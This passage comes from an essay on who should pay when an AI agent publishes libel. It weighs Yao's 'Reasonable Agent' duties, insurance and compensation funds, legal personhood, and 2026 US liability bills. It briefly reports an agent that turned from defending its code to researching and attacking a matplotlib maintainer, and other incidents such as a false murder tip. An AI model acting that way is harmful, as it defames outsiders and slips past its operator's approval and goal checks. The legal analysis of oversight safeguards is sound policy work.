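The cheapest precaution isn't always easy to identify. Reading one post takes the operator a few minutes. Building an approval step is much more expensive, but the software maker does it once for all its users. A court would have to estimate these costs and how many operators would leave the step switched on. Putting the whole loss on the party with the cheapest precaution could also weaken the others' reasons to be careful. For example, a developer that expects the software maker to pay for every libel has less reason to train its model to check accusations.

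Dividing fault by percentage avoids that problem, because more than one party can be careless. But it makes the result less predictable, since nothing in the photographer's case determines whether the software maker's share should be 25% or 10%.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, meant to give courts a more definite test than a general inquiry into care. It would give developers four duties. He uses "developer" to mean whoever builds the agent, so for a home-made agent like the one that attacked Shambaugh, several of the duties would fall mainly on the software maker.

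- Constraint verification: before any act that is irreversible, affects an outsider, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent describes the act and gets a person's approval.
- Epistemic transparency: when someone may rely on the agent's output for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- Runtime grounding: during long tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing what the person wanted. It might do this by limiting the number of tool calls, asking for permission again or checking sources before the agent makes a factual claim.
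- Forensic logging: whoever controls the logging keeps a record that nobody can change without leaving a trace.

Yao applies constraint verification and runtime grounding to the attack on Shambaugh. An approval step would have shown the operator the draft, and a check on the agent's goals might have caught the change from defending its code to researching a maintainer. Epistemic transparency could also have helped by placing a note beside each unsupported detail. Without those notes, the operator might reasonably say that reading the post wouldn't have revealed which details were false.

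A court can check whether these features existed by examining the code, the interface and the logs. Yao thinks this is more practical than asking a judge or jury whether a model's output was reasonable, which may require expertise in machine learning. That is an advantage, but a company could install every feature and still have an agent that libels people, because the features work badly or users ignore them. Besides habitual approval, Yao worries that warnings about uncertainty may overwhelm users and that some may try to bypass the checks. He recommends experiments to find out. Until someone runs them, courts should treat the presence of a feature as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence.

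If a user knowingly turns off the approval step, Yao would assign the user more of the fault or let the developer argue that the user had assumed the risk, but he wouldn't always excuse the design.

This approach works fairly well when the user is the victim, as when an agent commits its user to an expensive sponsorship. But Shambaugh and the photographer never agreed to anything. An operator's choice can affect how the operator and the maker split the cost of compensation, but there is no good reason for it to reduce the amount an outsider receives.

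Under several liability, shifting fault to the operator would reduce the photographer's compensation. If the operator had knowingly switched off an approval step and the court moved 20 percentage points of fault from the software maker to the operator, the maker's share would fall to 5%, and the photographer would receive $20,000 instead of $40,000. Under joint liability, she would still receive $100,000. Yao's standard therefore protects outsiders much better if a legislature combines it with joint liability or a compensation fund. He acknowledges that his framework identifies who should be liable but doesn't ensure that the victim gets paid.

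### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could deal with that problem more directly. The Stanford group's idea is to require insurance for agents that speak in public, as most places do for drivers. Some insurers have started to sell suitable policies, and Yao cites one for small businesses that HSB announced in March 2026.

Insurance can also encourage care if careful operators pay less for it. Yao suggests charging lower premiums for agents that have the features in his standard and higher ones for agents with few limits. Policies also commonly exclude statements that the insured person knew were false, so a person who ordered a malicious post would usually not be covered.

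Requiring operators to buy insurance wouldn't by itself help the photographer, because an operator who hides from lawsuits probably won't buy a policy. Britain partly solves this problem for cars through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which is funded by insurers and compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for agents could charge every insured operator, or every developer, a small levy and pay the photographer even if nobody knows whose model wrote the post.

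Such a fund would be harder to run than one for car accidents. A broken leg is fairly good evidence that something hit the victim, but a claimant could have an agent libel them anonymously from a rented server and then apply for compensation. The fund would need to verify that the post was false and that the victim suffered a loss, and it would probably have to cap payments for injury to reputation. Many victims most want a public finding that the accusation was false, and the fund couldn't give them that unless it had the power to make such findings.

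### Legal personhood and legal duties

Powell and others have proposed treating some AI systems as legal persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, gives a more limited reason for changing an agent's legal status. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, and the institute argues that an AI agent can't truly commit one unless it has a legal duty that it can breach.

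The institute contrasts this with a "Fictive Approach", in which courts compare what an AI did with what a human might have done. It warns that such comparisons may hide important differences between people and software. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to judge programs by the standard of a reasonable person is open to this criticism. For instance, a human blogger who wrote and published 1,000-word posts back to back would be reckless, but speed alone is little evidence of how carefully an agent checked its claims.

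To hold an operator liable for letting an agent post content the operator hadn't read, a court doesn't need to find that the agent broke a duty. Legal duties for agents would matter mainly when lawmakers wanted a careful operator to pay anyway. A legislature could achieve that more simply by imposing strict liability on operators.

Giving agents full legal personhood might make victims worse off. If the agent could be a defendant, the court in the photographer's case might assign it the operator's 60% share. Under several liability, she would lose that share even if someone later found the operator, because the agent has no money. An operator could also set up an agent as a company with $100 in its account and let the company be held liable. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring such a company to hold enough money or insurance, but the victim's protection would then come from that requirement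 rather than from the agent's legal status.

### Proposals in Washington

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability laws. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think these laws would work better than new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Bessent telling Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

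That sounds like strict liability for developers, but current law doesn't generally provide it. As Eastland points out, there are few precedents on who pays for the damage an agent causes or how careful companies have to be. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and other incidents, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose such incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences for companies that didn't. The warning may influence developers, but a libel victim can't sue under it.

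Existing law may also leave some victims with nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns, according to Stanciuc, that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. The problem is greatest where the law requires intent, as the main federal hacking statute does. In libel, it mostly affects public figures, who must prove actual malice even if the operator hadn't read the post.

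The AI Agent Accountability Act, backed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, addresses hacking by agents. The bill would amend the hacking statute and set separate tests for operators and developers, according to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

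The bill would not help Shambaugh, because the matplotlib agent posted from its own account and did not break into any system. A similar bill about defamatory posts would have an odd result in his case. The operator, who says they never saw the post, might escape liability because they didn't know what the agent would do, while a developer that should have known its model invents details would have to defend its safeguards. That may make sense for hacking, where a developer can test what its model can do, but it fits libel less well because the operator decides whether anyone reviews the posts.

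Hawley presented the bill as a rule about carelessly made products. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he argued that companies should be responsible if they make an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it causes significant harm, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about losing ground to China. Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged fears about the technology but insisted that the country must continue to innovate. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding".

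Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law was flexible enough to handle many new situations, and that the Federal Trade Commission could also use its power against unfair and deceptive practices. But he encouraged Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack, and recommended holding both strictly liable when such an attack leads to death or serious physical injury. Neither change would cover a damaged reputation, though it seems sensible to reserve strict liability for the most serious harms.

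A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Third parties are the right group to protect from an agent's libel, since neither Shambaugh nor the photographer was anyone's customer. But the draft would face the same First Amendment obstacle as other forms of strict liability.

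Two other proposals would use more familiar rules. The first, the AI LEAD Act from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to a summary by the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the federal government, the states and private individuals could all sue over defective design or a failure to warn. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, which would help if a Chinese company's model wrote a libel. According to a longer committee summary, the bill would also apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm came earlier. In principle, it could therefore cover the attack on Shambaugh, if he sued in time and the Act protected reputation. However, its findings, reproduced by congress.wiki, describe rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech", which a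 developer would cite to argue that the Act doesn't cover a blog post.

The Trump America AI Act, a draft bill by Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, would instead give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This standard is close to ordinary negligence. Covering both parties is an advantage, but courts would still have to divide the damages between them.

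Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act focuses less on liability. In a June summary, Senator Warner's office (2026) proposes a Federal Trade Commission registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", which websites could use to recognise approved products. The registry wouldn't necessarily identify the owner of a home-made agent, so the photographer might learn only that the agent wasn't listed.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Graham (2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, but LaCasse described it a day later as only planned. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

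The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats will control it after winning the November midterm elections, and they plan many bills on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The bills may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, but EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) notes that the plans didn't identify a specific bill. Trump could also veto anything they pass.

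### Free software

Joint liability is hardest on defendants who have money and can be found. Under it, a volunteer who helped write free agent software and was 25% at fault could owe $62,500 of the $100,000 in damages, or all of it if the developer couldn't pay. Volunteers earn nothing from their software to cover such a claim, so some would probably stop contributing or contribute anonymously. That would make the software harder to maintain and wouldn't compensate many victims.

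A legislature could exempt volunteers, as the European Union does in its product liability directive, but it would have to decide who takes over their share. If the photographer bears it, she loses $25,000 under several liability. If the developer bears it, it pays for the lack of an approval step in a program it didn't write. That is easier to justify when a company builds the free program into its own product, because the company can add the missing step before selling the product.

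Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar difficulty. Their developers can't see what an agent is doing or switch it off, and a user can remove some of the safety training. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Strict liability could have a similar effect to a ban, because a developer that can neither monitor a model nor charge for its use might stop releasing it. Negligence would be less likely to have that effect, because the developer could still release the model if it took reasonable care beforehand.

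### Lawful speech

A developer gains little from any one post, so heavy liability could make it too cautious. Suppose a developer earns ten cents when its model writes a critical review, and one review in 10,000 leads to a libel claim that costs it $100,000. Its expected cost is $10 per review. Unless it can charge customers enough to cover this, it will do better to stop the model from writing critical reviews. The other 9,999 reviews might be lawful, and some would warn people about dangerous builders or dishonest landlords.

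An operator is better placed than a developer to decide whether a post is worth the risk. Someone who badly wants to warn others about a builder may value the post at far more than $10, and can reduce the risk by checking the facts first. The operator also knows whether the builder left the roof unfinished, while the developer usually has to rely on the operator's account. This is a good reason to hold operators mainly responsible for what an agent posts, even though developers are easier to find.

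Liability limited to careless design would give companies less reason to block lawful criticism, provided courts didn't treat every false post as proof of carelessness. A developer could then let its model write harsh but lawful reviews as long as it had taken reasonable steps to prevent invented accusations. Software makers could satisfy much of their duty by giving users a reliable way to approve posts before publication, without judging the posts themselves.

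The effect on lawful speech also depends on how the law treats developers whose models refuse to discuss a named person. If refusing carries no legal risk and discussing the person carries some, even a negligence rule will push cautious companies to make their models refuse. Courts could reduce that pressure by considering the value of lawful criticism when they decide whether a design is reasonable.
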